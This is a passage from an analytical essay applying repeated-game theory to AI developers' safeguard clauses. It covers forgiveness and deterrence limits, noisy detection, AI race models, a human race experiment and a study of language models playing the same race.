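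Despite these results, ordinary Forgiver need not collapse as soon as a rival understands it. In Zagorsky and colleagues' computed payoffs for b = 3, the strategies that outscored Forgiver when playing against a Forgiver included tit-for-tat (178.1) and unconditional cooperation (177.2). Forgiver itself earned 174.8 and a constant defector 148.4. A rival that switched to tit-for-tat or unconditional cooperation would still keep its safeguards most of the time. The longer-term danger is drift towards unconditional cooperation, and Park and colleagues found that their random strategies are vulnerable to it too.

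In simulations of evolution with errors in 2% of moves, players cooperated less when they took turns than when they moved simultaneously, especially if the benefit of cooperation was moderate compared with the cost. Cooperation was unlikely to evolve in games shorter than about ten rounds. In other simulations, a player sometimes moved twice before the other could respond, as happens when one developer releases models faster than its rival. Players still relied on similar strategies, but cooperation was most likely when they alternated regularly.

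Win-stay lose-shift might work better with a longer memory when players take turns. Neill found a class of strategies, called Firm Pavlov, that remember more of the game. In turn-taking play they cooperate with each other, exploit unconditional cooperators and resist defectors. Park and colleagues, however, found that among fixed rules that remember two moves by each player, only constant defection is evolutionarily stable over a wide range of conditions. Cooperation still evolved about as often as in the simultaneous game, so the lack of a stable cooperative rule did not prevent it.

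Recent work has extended the theory but has not tested it on companies or governments. Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe (2026), in *Adaptive dynamics of alternating prisoner's dilemma with memory N*, analyse how strategies with limited memory change when players take turns. *Strategic enforcement of linear payoff relations* covers three players who take turns, which is closer to an industry with several leading developers.

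### Win-stay lose-shift as a safeguard clause

A developer would have good reason not to write win-stay lose-shift into its policy. Even in the simultaneous game, where the rule works best, it restores cooperation only after a release in which both developers have cut their safeguards. Later cooperation makes up for this loss in the game, but no later release can undo the harm if someone steals a model's weights or a model escapes its developer's control. If each release with weakened safeguards carried a 1% chance of such a disaster, one mistake would create a total risk of about 3% under win-stay lose-shift and 2% under contrition. The second developer's cut matters less for some kinds of misuse, because a person seeking help with a weapon needs only one unprotected model.

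The clause-holder would also respond perversely if a rival corrected its own mistake by restoring its safeguards at the next release. It would find that cutting had worked to its advantage and would keep its own safeguards reduced. The rival could get it to restore them only by cutting again. This behavior conflicts with OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival.

Worse, the rule counts a cut that nobody answers as a success. If a developer's monitoring failed without its rivals noticing, as OpenAI's apparently did before the Hugging Face incident, a developer following the rule would leave the monitoring off, and an accidental lapse would become permanent policy. The essay *The Pavlov Strategy* describes this tendency as "pushing boundaries". A company is unlikely to publish such a rule, but it could come to follow one by treating each release without bad consequences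 as evidence that it needs less protection.

Forgiver avoids the last two problems, since a developer using it restores its safeguards after one relaxed release and never continues a cut because its rival did not respond. It is also easier to explain to the public than a random decision to forgive. But it lets a rival make a second cut without retaliation, and it recovers from mistakes only if the two developers take turns. A developer that cannot predict its rival's release dates would be safer with some generosity, which works whether or not the developers take turns.

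## How much forgiveness leaves deterrence intact

A rival will keep its safeguards only if it would lose more than it gains by deliberately cutting them, and each cut that the clause-holder forgives reduces that loss. The limit on forgiveness derived here from the standard donation game accounts for impatience, misreading and slow discovery, which Molander's bound leaves out. Nobody has tested this limit on AI developers.

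### The deterrence limit

Suppose the clause-holder plays generous tit-for-tat and the rival is deciding whether to keep its safeguards at its next release. Keeping them lowers the rival's payoff by c but makes the clause-holder more likely to keep its own safeguards one release later.

As before, the clause-holder cuts in reply with probability (1−q)α if the rival kept its safeguards, and with probability (1−q)(1−β) if the rival cut them. By keeping its safeguards, the rival therefore lowers the chance of a reply by

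(1−q)(1−β) − (1−q)α = (1−q)(1−α−β).

A reply costs the rival b. It comes one release later, so the rival values the loss at δb. Cutting doesn't pay as long as δ(1−q)(1−α−β)b is at least c, and solving for q gives the deterrence limit:

q ≤ 1 − c / (δ(1−α−β)b).

A lower c raises the limit because the rival saves less by cutting its safeguards. A larger b also raises it, provided that the clause-holder's weaker safeguards hurt the rival. A lower δ reduces it because the rival saves immediately, before the clause-holder replies. The factor 1−α−β measures how closely the clause-holder's record follows what the rival did, and equals 1 if the clause-holder never errs. If α + β = 1, the clause-holder is as likely to record a cut when the rival kept its safeguards as when it cut them, so the rival has no reason to keep them. With perfect records and a fully patient rival, the formula reduces to the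 classical bound.

The limit on forgiveness applies to any plan the rival might make, not just a single cut. Generous tit-for-tat responds only to the rival's last move, so each cut has its own chance of drawing a reply. The rival gains nothing by bunching its cuts or spacing them out.

Neill argues that a player should cooperate only if doing so makes the other side significantly more likely to cooperate on later turns. In the donation game, that means an increase of at least c/(δb), or 37 percentage points when b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9. Noise and forgiveness both make the clause-holder's response depend less on what the rival does, so when there is more noise, the clause-holder can forgive less before the increase falls to 37 points.

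### More noise, less room to forgive

The table uses the same values of b, c and δ, and assumes that false alarms and missed cuts are equally common. The third column shows how often two developers keep their safeguards if both forgive as much as the limit allows. The last column shows the forgiveness rate at which they would keep their safeguards in 90% of releases, whether or not that rate deters deliberate cuts.

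| Rate of each error | Deterrence limit | Safeguards kept at the limit | Forgiveness needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | 100% | 0% |
| 1% | 62% | 99% | 7% |
| 5% | 59% | 97% | 29% |
| 10% | 54% | 93% | 44% |
| 20% | 38% | 80% | 62% |
| 30% | 7% | 56% | 71% |

As errors become more common, developers need to forgive more often to keep safeguards in place, but they can forgive less often without encouraging deliberate cuts. At error rates of 5%, they need to forgive 29% of recorded cuts to keep safeguards in place 90% of the time, and they could safely forgive twice as many. At 20%, they would need to forgive 62%, but a rival that expects more than 38% to be forgiven does better by cutting. Above error rates of about 13%, the forgiveness needed to meet the 90% target exceeds the most that still deters deliberate cuts. Once α + β exceeds about 63%, even strict tit-for-tat fails to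 deter them.

A clause-holder should usually forgive at a rate well below the limit. At the limit, the rival does equally well by keeping its safeguards or cutting them, so a small mistake about b or c could lead it to cut. At error rates of 5%, a forgiveness rate of one third still keeps safeguards in place 92% of the time, and it deters the rival even if b is only 1.85 times c. The limit also depends heavily on the payoffs. With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it is only about 19% at the same error rates and the same δ, and two developers who forgive that much keep their safeguards about 85% of the time.

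The limit depends only on the sum of α and β, but how often developers keep their safeguards depends on each rate separately. If 5% of kept releases cause false alarms and the clause-holder misses 20% of cuts, the limit is 51%, and developers at the limit keep their safeguards 96% of the time. If the two rates are reversed, the limit is still 51%, but developers keep their safeguards only 84% of the time. When both developers mean to keep their safeguards, false alarms start the feuds and missed cuts help end them.

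The rival's unintended lapses don't change the limit, as long as a lapse also saves the rival the cost of the safeguards. If a developer that tries to keep its safeguards fails 5% of the time, trying costs 5% less on average and earns 5% less in return, so whether trying is worthwhile doesn't change. But lapses by the clause-holder lower the limit, because the rival has less to lose from a reply if the clause-holder's safeguards would sometimes have failed anyway. A 5% lapse rate lowers the limit from 59% to 57%.

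The simulations of Zagorsky and colleagues, in which players take turns, show how forgiveness can both help and hurt a player. At b = 3, two players using Grim, which never forgives, earned 28.1 points each, compared with 174.8 for two Forgivers. But against a constant defector, Forgiver lost 36.1 points and tit-for-tat gained 5.1. More frequent errors increased the share of unconditional cooperators in the cooperative populations.

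Dal Bó also asked whether a strategy can repel an invasion of a given size by any mixture of other strategies. Grim and constant defection fail this test, while win-stay lose-shift passes it. But the analysis assumes very patient players who rarely make errors, which puts the deterrence limit close to its maximum, so forgiveness carries little risk. The result doesn't justify the same generosity between impatient developers who misread each other at one release in five.

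### Slow discovery

If the clause-holder discovers a cut late and responds L releases after it instead of one, the rival discounts the reply L times. The limit becomes

q ≤ 1 − c / (δ^L(1−α−β)b).

The table assumes error rates of 5%, with b = 3 and c = 1.

| Releases until the reply | Limit at δ = 0.9 | Limit at δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 47% |
| 2 | 54% | 24% |
| 3 | 49% | No deterrence |
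| 5 | 37% | No deterrence |
| 9 | 4% | No deterrence |
| 10 | No deterrence | No deterrence |

A patient rival still has reason to behave if the reply comes several releases later, but an impatient one may be deterred by a reply after two releases and not by one after three. At δ = 0.9, a delay of five releases reduces the room for forgiveness about as much as raising both error rates from 5% to 20%. A clause-holder could therefore gain as much from faster inspections as from more accurate ones.

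*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition of the same form for a harsher rule. Players agree on how often to take each action, but each sees only the actions the others take. They cooperate until a statistical test finds enough evidence that somebody has broken the agreement, and then punish forever. Cooperation holds if the discount factor, raised to the power of the expected detection time, stays above a threshold, so players must be more patient when the test takes longer to detect a violation.

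### Short horizons and large prizes

A short horizon can leave no room for forgiveness. With error rates of 5% and a reply at the next release, a clause-holder can forgive at most 26% of recorded cuts and still deter the rival if δ is 0.5, which corresponds to an expected game of two releases. If δ falls below about 0.37, the clause-holder cannot deter the rival even by forgiving no cuts.

A large one-time prize has a similar effect even when the game is long. Suppose δ is again 0.9, but cutting safeguards at one release would give the rival a 1% chance of a commercial lead worth 100. The rival then gains 2 from the cut instead of 1, half from the saved cost and half from the expected prize, and the limit on forgiveness for that release falls from 59% to 18%. If the chance of the lead were 1.5%, the rival would gain 2.5, and even a clause-holder that never forgave would not deter the cut,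 because it would take away only 2.43 on average.

The clause-holder could threaten to keep its safeguards low for several releases. That would give a rival more reason not to cut its own safeguards, but it would also make every false alarm more damaging. The threat would not work if cutting could win the rival a lead so large that it no longer cared what the clause-holder did.

### Random and counted forgiveness

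The deterrence limit applies to a clause-holder that forgives at random. A developer might prefer a rule it could explain more easily, such as overlooking an isolated cut and responding to repeated ones. Tit-for-two-tats does this by responding only after two recorded cuts in a row. It protects honest rivals well, because if false alarms occur at 5% of releases, two in a row occur in only one of every 400 pairs of releases.

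But a rival can avoid replies by cutting safeguards only at every second release, as Tester did in Axelrod's second tournament. The clause-holder's errors deter this slightly, because a false alarm next to a real cut looks like a repeated offence. At error rates of 5%, each alternate cut gains the rival 1 and loses it only about 0.23 through extra replies. Even at 20%, the loss is only about 0.62. A rival can't exploit random forgiveness this way.

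Tester defected on its first move to check whether the other program would retaliate. If the other program ever did, Tester cooperated and then played tit-for-tat for the rest of the game. Otherwise it cooperated twice and then alternated between defecting and cooperating. A generous tit-for-tat player that forgives a third of defections would first retaliate after one and a half defections on average.

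Another entry, Tranquilizer, was more patient. It usually cooperated for the first dozen or two dozen moves, then tried a single defection, and defected more often if the other side let it. It never defected twice in a row or on more than a quarter of its moves while its average payoff stayed at 2.25 or higher. A sensible clause-holder would find this hard to handle, because it would have good reason to give a rival with a long, careful record the benefit of the doubt, and a rival that used Tranquilizer's strategy would build that record before defecting.

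Neither program did well, finishing forty-sixth and twenty-seventh, but both helped determine how well other entries did. Axelrod found that an entry's scores against five programs, including these two, predicted its overall score almost perfectly. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament* confirms this with the original code, where scores against the same five programs account for about 96% of the variation in overall scores.

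The reconstruction also suggests that random forgiveness can survive among such opponents. When the researchers added strategies from a later tournament to the original field, generous tit-for-tat with a forgiveness rate of one third came third, just ahead of ordinary tit-for-tat.

Cooperative players fared worse in the original field once noise was added. When the researchers gave each move a 1% chance of coming out wrong, the average cooperation rate fell from 75% to 65%, and the winner cooperated slightly less than that, in 61% of its moves. Generous strategies did better in Bendor and colleagues' noisy tournament, so how much generosity helps evidently depends on the other players. Many of Axelrod's entrants would probably have written more forgiving programs if they had expected errors.

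### Counting over a longer period

A clause-holder could also count recorded cuts over many releases and act only when there are too many to explain as false alarms. With α = 5%, an honest rival has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten releases but only about a 1% chance of three or more, so a clause-holder that waits for three recorded cuts will rarely act against an honest rival.

This leaves room for deliberate cuts. If β is also 5%, one deliberate cut in ten releases raises the chance of a response from about 1% to 7%, two raise it to 31%, and three to 90%. If the clause-holder responds with a single cut after the tenth release and δ = 0.9, a rival that cuts its safeguards at all ten releases saves about 6.5 and loses at most about 1.05.

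A much harsher response doesn't fully solve the problem. Even if three recorded cuts ended cooperation permanently, a single cut at the first release would save 1 and reduce expected future payoff by only about 0.4, because the punishment is distant and unlikely.

In *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, Radner (1985) studied how such reviews can work when an employer cannot observe a worker's effort, only successes and failures that depend partly on luck. The employer pays the worker in full during a review period and then counts the successes. If they fall short of the expected number by more than an agreed margin, the two stop cooperating for a penalty period before a new review begins.

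Radner lets the margin grow with the length of the review, but less than proportionally. Luck tends to even out over a long review, so an honest worker is less likely to fail even though the margin hides a smaller share of shirking. The same happens when a clause-holder counts cuts. Over 100 releases, it could wait for eleven recorded cuts with about a 1% chance of acting against an honest rival. It would then tolerate recorded cuts in up to 10% of releases instead of 20%. Radner also lengthens the penalty period in proportion to the review, a rule that a single cut after ten releases does not follow.

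The drawback is that collecting evidence takes time, and the threat of a later penalty has less effect on someone who cares less about the future. Radner shows that the outcome can come arbitrarily close to full efficiency if both sides are patient enough, but no AI developer could wait for 100 major releases.

Reviews also create bad incentives near the end of the review period. A worker who has already met the target has no reason to keep trying, and neither does one who can no longer reach it. In the ten-release example, a rival that knows it has no recorded cuts after eight releases can cut at the last two without risk, because it can't reach three. Radner suggests rewarding performance above the target and imposing longer penalties for larger shortfalls, though it is unclear whether these changes would give the best possible result.

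The clause-holder could hide its count so that the rival would not know when it was safe to cut. In *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025) found that such private evidence brings only small gains to someone who can commit to a rule in advance. As players become more patient, the remaining inefficiency shrinks at a similar rate whether the signals are public or private. A hidden count would also prevent a wrongly accused rival from disputing the record.

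Capitaine and colleagues point out that auditors and anti-doping authorities already act on accumulated evidence. An auditor compares a company's accounts with statistical expectations and investigates results that don't fit. Under the Athlete Biological Passport, officials track an athlete's blood and other markers over time and sanction the athlete when natural variation becomes a sufficiently unlikely explanation.

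Their own rule comes in two versions. The first tests continuously and caps the chance of ever punishing an innocent player, however long the game lasts, but it protects only against players who keep deviating in the same way. The second version tests separate blocks of rounds and can deter any pattern of deviation, but it gives no overall guarantee against false punishment. A clause-holder facing a rival that plans its cuts around the test would need the second version, and would therefore have to accept some risk of acting against an innocent developer.

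A developer can combine long reviews with quicker responses. In Axelrod's second tournament, Otto Borufsen's entry usually played much like tit-for-tat, with added rules for escaping feuds. Every 25 moves, it also checked how often its opponent had cooperated, and switched to defecting if the opponent seemed random or highly uncooperative. It ranked third in the original tournament. In the reconstruction, it won about 31% of the 25,000 reruns, against 63% for tit-for-tat. With 1% noise, it finished tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat.

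### A higher standard of proof

Random forgiveness excuses real cuts and false alarms in the same proportion. A clause-holder could instead forgive accusations backed by weak evidence and respond to those it can prove. This lowers the false-alarm rate α but raises the miss rate β.

The donation game shows when that is worthwhile. If both developers forgive as much as the deterrence limit allows, the share of releases without safeguards is

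c/(δb − c) × α/(1−α−β).

The first factor doesn't depend on the evidence, but the second shrinks as the ratio (1−β)/α rises. This ratio is how many times more likely the clause-holder is to record a cut when one happened than when none did. The table compares three illustrative standards, again with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9.

| Standard of proof | False alarms (α) | Missed cuts (β) | Deterrence limit | Safeguards kept at the limit |
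|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 20% | 51% | 96% |
| Strict | 1% | 50% | 24% | 99% |
| Very strict | 0.1% | 70% | No deterrence | – |

Under the strict standard, the clause-holder can forgive fewer of the cuts it records, but both developers keep their safeguards more often because most false alarms are never recorded. The ratio of detections to false alarms rises from 16 under the ordinary standard to 50 under the strict one. It reaches 300 under the very strict standard, but the clause-holder then catches too few real cuts to deter cutting. With these payoffs, it has to respond to at least 37% of real cuts, however reliable its accusations are.

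Stricter proof matters more when a clause-holder watches several rivals. If it follows five and misreads each at 5% of releases, it has a 23% chance of at least one false alarm each time all five release a model. To lower that to 5%, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 1% per rival. Capitaine and colleagues make a similar correction by dividing the permitted chance of a false punishment by the number of players.

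Another way to improve the evidence is to wait and see whether the suspicious behaviour continues. Au and Nau (2006), in *Maintaining Cooperation in Noisy Environments*, describe a program, DBS, that learns the other player's usual behaviour during the game. When a move departs from that behaviour, DBS treats it as an accident at first and checks the next few moves. If the same departure happens several times, DBS treats it as a change of strategy and adjusts its own. It can therefore overlook several accidental defections in a row and still respond to a player that keeps exploiting it.

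Au and Nau entered nine versions of DBS, a program that learns what to expect from each opponent, in a 2005 tournament in which 10% of moves went wrong. Seven finished in the top ten of 165 programs, and the best came third. The two programs ahead of it each had a group of helper programs that deliberately fed them points. Tit-for-two-tats finished thirtieth, only three places above tit-for-tat, so forgiving a fixed number of defections helped far less than learning about each opponent.

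DBS depends on opponents that behave predictably and on games long enough to reveal their habits. AI developers offer fewer observations, and they may change their safeguards for reasons unrelated to their rivals. With error rates of 5% and δ = 0.9, waiting one more release before replying lowers the deterrence limit by about five percentage points, so the wait is worthwhile only if it considerably improves the evidence. At δ = 0.7, it lowers the limit by 23 points.

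OpenAI's requirement to "rigorously confirm" a rival's conduct is a high standard of proof. In the example, it would leave deterrence intact only if OpenAI confirmed and acted on at least 37% of real cuts. If OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival halved the rival's loss from its response, that minimum would rise to 74%. Any decision not to use its permission to adjust would also count as forgiveness.

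## Whether relaxing safeguards punishes a rival

The deterrence limit assumes that a rival loses b when the clause-holder relaxes its safeguards, but nobody has shown that AI developers would lose that much. If the loss is small, relaxing safeguards won't deter the rival, however rarely the clause-holder forgives.

### What a rival loses

A developer that spends less on testing and monitoring can release sooner, charge less and refuse fewer requests, so it may overtake its rival or win some of the rival's customers. Spending less also raises the chance of a disaster that would hurt the whole industry, including the rival.

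Nearly all of the severe harm that OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent would fall on people who work for neither OpenAI nor its rival. Their losses would affect the rival only through lawsuits, new laws or a loss of public trust. Relaxing safeguards in response to a rival's conduct can therefore do great harm while barely affecting that company.

A small extension of the donation game separates the commercial loss from the shared danger. Suppose that relaxing safeguards for one round saves a developer 2, lets it take 1 in business from the other, and adds d to each developer's expected loss from a disaster. Keeping safeguards then costs a developer c = 3 − d, and it gains b = 1 + d when the other keeps them. The limits below assume δ = 0.9 and error rates of 5%.

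| Shared danger (d) | Cost of keeping (c) | Value of the other's keeping (b) | Deterrence limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | No deterrence |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | No deterrence |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 26% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 59% |
| 4 | −1 | 5 | Nothing to deter |

Without any shared danger, a developer gains 3 by cutting its safeguards, and its rival's reply takes away only 1. Other numbers would give the same result, because a developer that wins only the business its rival loses, and also saves the cost of its safeguards, always gains more than an equal reply can take back. Commercial losses alone therefore can't deter a rival in this model. Setting d to 2 gives the familiar example of b = 3 and c = 1. When d is 3 or more, a developer gains nothing by cutting safeguards, even if its rival doesn't reply.

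Section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework allows an adjustment only if OpenAI assesses that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. If that assessment is right, relaxing safeguards in reply to a rival adds almost no shared danger, and the rival loses only business. The condition therefore protects the public but also removes most of what could deter the rival. At d = 2, the rival would still gain 1 by cutting safeguards, and the reply would take away at most 0.81 on average.

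### Threats that endanger their author

At d = 4, the clause-holder would lose 1 by carrying out its threat, so a rival that knows this has little reason to believe the threat. That doesn't matter if the rival also puts d at 4, because the rival would also lose by cutting its safeguards.

The problem arises when the two developers disagree about d. Suppose the clause-holder puts it at 4 and its rival puts it at 0.5. The rival expects to gain 2.5 by cutting safeguards and to lose only 1.5 if the clause-holder replies. It would cut them even if it believed the threat, and it has good reason to doubt it. A safeguard clause therefore does least to deter rivals that don't take the danger seriously, and those are the rivals a careful developer has most reason to fear.

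The table also assumes that each developer's cut adds its own danger. For some disasters, one careless developer is enough and a second adds no further danger. With the same savings and business at stake, a developer then gets 0 if both keep, 3 − d if it alone cuts, 2 − d if both cut, and −1 − d if it alone keeps. Once the rival has cut, the clause-holder gains 3 by following, however large d is, because it faces the danger either way. This makes its threat to reply believable, but a rival that continues to cut loses only 1 when the clause-holder follows.

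Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a similar result for a race to build AI that can do all human intellectual work. A catastrophe would harm the leader and the follower equally, so the harm cancels out when each decides whether to deploy or wait, and the prospect of a larger catastrophe doesn't make either of them wait. The argument depends on each developer expecting the other to continue regardless.

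Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which developers choose before the race begins. There, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. The two results are compatible, and both appear in the example with one careless developer. If d is above 3, each developer does best by keeping if it expects the other to keep and cutting if it expects the other to cut.

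### Models of AI races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known early model, in which several teams each choose a level of safety once and cannot respond to each other's choices. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is its probability of avoiding disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures the enmity between teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that these payoffs assume a disaster affects everyone equally.

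The risk of a shared disaster restrains teams less the more they mind losing. Suppose two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, and capability and safety range equally widely. If their enmity is 1, meaning that losing is as bad as a disaster, each team chooses a safety level of one half and the chance of disaster is 50%. If their enmity is 0.5, both choose full safety. With five teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. When a clause-holder relaxes its safeguards, the added risk of disaster therefore doesn't punish a rival that considers losing just as bad.

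Armstrong and colleagues also found that, in their model, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two hostile teams learn each other's capabilities, because a team takes more risks when it knows that its competitor is close. This is a reason for caution about the capability measures that OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed publishing. The finding doesn't count against inspecting safeguards, because the model has no repeated rounds in which a team could respond to what an inspection found.

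*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) does allow responses. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms choose speed rather than safeguards, but the same question arises of whether a threat to race is believable.

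The answer depends on how likely the disaster is. For illustration, let a firm's profit grow at a rate of 2 with its own capability and shrink at a rate of 1 with its rival's, and let safety research move at half the top speed of development. With a constant risk whenever development is ahead of safety research, the model has three ranges:

- **Below 0.5 per unit of time**, racing is better for both firms than keeping pace with safety research, so no threat can hold them to that pace.
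- **Between 0.5 and 1**, racing and pacing are both stable. A firm can keep its rival to the pace by threatening to race forever after any departure, and the threat is believable because racing is its best response to a rival that races.
- **Above 1**, a firm does better by slowing down even if its rival races. The threat is no longer believable, but pacing doesn't need one.

Forgiveness could weaken deterrence only in the middle range, where late discovery also matters most. If a firm's progress there stays hidden for long enough, the firm can build a lead that its rival's response will not erase. Above the upper threshold, firms can sustain pacing no matter how late they discover each other's progress.

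Both firms in that model agree on the risk. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model, in which each firm suspects that the other will never stop, whatever the danger. Stopping is permanent, and each firm learns of the other's stop only after a delay. If trust is low, the firms always race until disaster strikes. At intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster can both be stable. Faster detection sometimes makes things worse, because a firm that will soon learn of its rival's stop is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

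### An experiment on AI races

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. The experiment builds on a model from *To regulate or not* (2019), by The Anh Han and colleagues, in which safe development is slower and costs more, and the risk of unsafe development falls only on the developer that chose it. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the study. Each played a company racing against one other company.

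In each round, the two participants simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice advanced a participant's company by one step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which gives nine rounds on average. Participants could see each other's previous choice, progress and accumulated risk. The company that had advanced further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

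Unsafe choices raised the risk of a setback, which wiped out everything the participant had earned in the race. Only participants who won or tied could have a setback. The risk was the share of rounds in which the participant had chosen unsafe, multiplied by the treatment's maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 60% maximum, a participant who won after choosing unsafe in half of the rounds had a 30% chance of losing those earnings.

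The choices also earned points in each round:

| Own choice | Other's choice | Payoff | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Safe | T | 2.4 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | P | 2 |
| Safe | Safe | R | 1 |
| Safe | Unsafe | S | 0.6 |

Here P is higher than R, so two unsafe players earn more than two safe ones. Game theorists call this game Deadlock. In donation-game terms, playing safe lowers a player's own payoff by c = 1.4, whatever the other does, and raises the other's by only b = 0.4. Playing unsafe in reply can take away at most 0.4 from a rival that gained 1.4 by playing unsafe, so tit-for-tat doesn't deter unsafe play, whether it is strict or forgiving at any rate. A threat to play unsafe forever also fails, because the rival would earn 2 per round when both play unsafe, instead of 1 when both play safe.

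Any deterrence has to come from the prize and the accumulated risk. Over an average race, two players who always choose safe each earn 9 points from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize, for a total of 59. Two who always choose unsafe each earn 68 points multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
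|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

Players do better when both are safe than when both are unsafe only if the maximum risk exceeds about 13%. If they could choose only between always safe and always unsafe, safe would be the best response to a safe opponent once the maximum risk reached about 51.5%. The 10% treatment is therefore still a Deadlock over the whole race, while in the other two each player does best by matching the other. No treatment had a maximum risk between 13% and 51.5%, the range that would produce a prisoner's dilemma.

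Brief lapses are more tempting than they look from these totals, because a lead of half a step wins the whole prize. In a race of exactly nine rounds with a maximum risk of 60%, a player who chooses unsafe only in the first round expects about 103 points if the other never responds. If the other responds with one unsafe choice in the next round, they tie and each expects 56, which is less than the 59 for staying safe. If the other player forgave more than about 6% of such lapses, lapsing would have a higher expected score than staying safe. Forgiving a lapse would also hurt the forgiving player, who would finish just behind with 8.6 points.

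Even a player who never forgives can't deter every lapse. Someone who first chooses unsafe in round five has a 20% chance that the race will end before the other can respond. At a maximum risk of 60%, that lapse gains about five points on average. (The calculations for brief lapses follow from the experiment's rules and aren't in the published study.)

After the first round, participants chose the unsafe option in 64% of decisions when the maximum risk was 10%, and in 56% at both 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered the prediction that raising the maximum from 60% to 90% would make people more careful, but it didn't. People's attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, didn't predict their choices in the race either.

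The other player's behaviour predicted participants' choices much better. The odds that a participant would choose unsafe were more than twice as high after an opponent's unsafe choice as after a safe one. Replying in kind is evidently common even when nobody has announced a clause, though it isn't clear from the data whether participants wanted to punish their opponent or just to keep up.

The finding in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, has weaker support. After a round in which both players had been safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out participants' first-round choices. After a participant's own unsafe choice, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play, if anything. All these analyses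 of the race's history were exploratory and don't establish what caused the choices.

For safeguard clauses, the largest gap in the experiment is that players' unsafe choices endangered only themselves. The loser faced no risk, so deliberately staying half a step behind could be a good strategy when the maximum risk was 90%. The experiment therefore does not show whether a danger to both players, or to outsiders, would have restrained people more.

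### The same race played by language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same two-player race and compared the models' first five rounds with those of the human participants. They also tested how well a participant's situation predicted each choice after the first round. The last column shows the opponent's previous choice as a share of the predictive weight.

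| Player | Unsafe choices | Weight of the opponent's last choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| Humans | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano chose the unsafe option about as often as people did, but its opponent's last move was a poor predictor of its next one. If a developer with a safeguard clause looks only at how often a rival cuts its safeguards, it could expect a response to its own conduct from a rival that ignores that conduct. Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe option 33% of the time overall, but in almost every decision at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

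Individual models also behaved more uniformly than people. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns and found all of them among the human participants, whereas 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. Telling a model to play as a risk-seeking executive instead of a risk-averse one raised its share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

In races with three to five players, adding competitors had no consistent effect on how often the models chose unsafe. GPT-5-nano did so 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83% and 87%.

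It is unclear how well the models understood the race. The researchers checked this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. Its later choices also changed when the researchers showed it the arithmetic for each option. Such results are better evidence about particular models and prompts than about how an AI company would treat a competitor.

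### Payoffs that leave room for forgiveness

Whether a clause-holder needs to worry about forgiving too much depends on the order of the rival's four payoffs.

| Rival's payoffs | When a deliberate cut pays | Effect of forgiveness on deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock: T > P > R > S | Always | None, because no reply deters |
| Prisoner's dilemma: T > R > P > S | When replies are too rare, weak or late | Too much removes deterrence |
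| Coordination: R > T and P > S | Only if the clause-holder is likely to cut | None, and it reassures the rival |
| Keeping always better: R > T and S > P | Never | None, because there is nothing to deter |

In a coordination game, a rival cuts safeguards because it fears the clause-holder will, so responding quickly to a doubtful report of cuts is dangerous. The clause-holder can safely forgive freely in such a game if it has judged the rival's payoffs correctly. But if the rival thinks the danger is much smaller than the clause-holder does, the rival's payoffs may be those of a prisoner's dilemma or Deadlock.

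Developers' public statements give some evidence about which game they think they are playing. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed that he would prefer it. If both meant it, and if safeguards resemble pauses in this respect, they rank mutual restraint above mutual racing, which rules out Deadlock. Neither said whether he would rather race while the others paused. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach, a worry that fits a prisoner's dilemma better than a coordination game.

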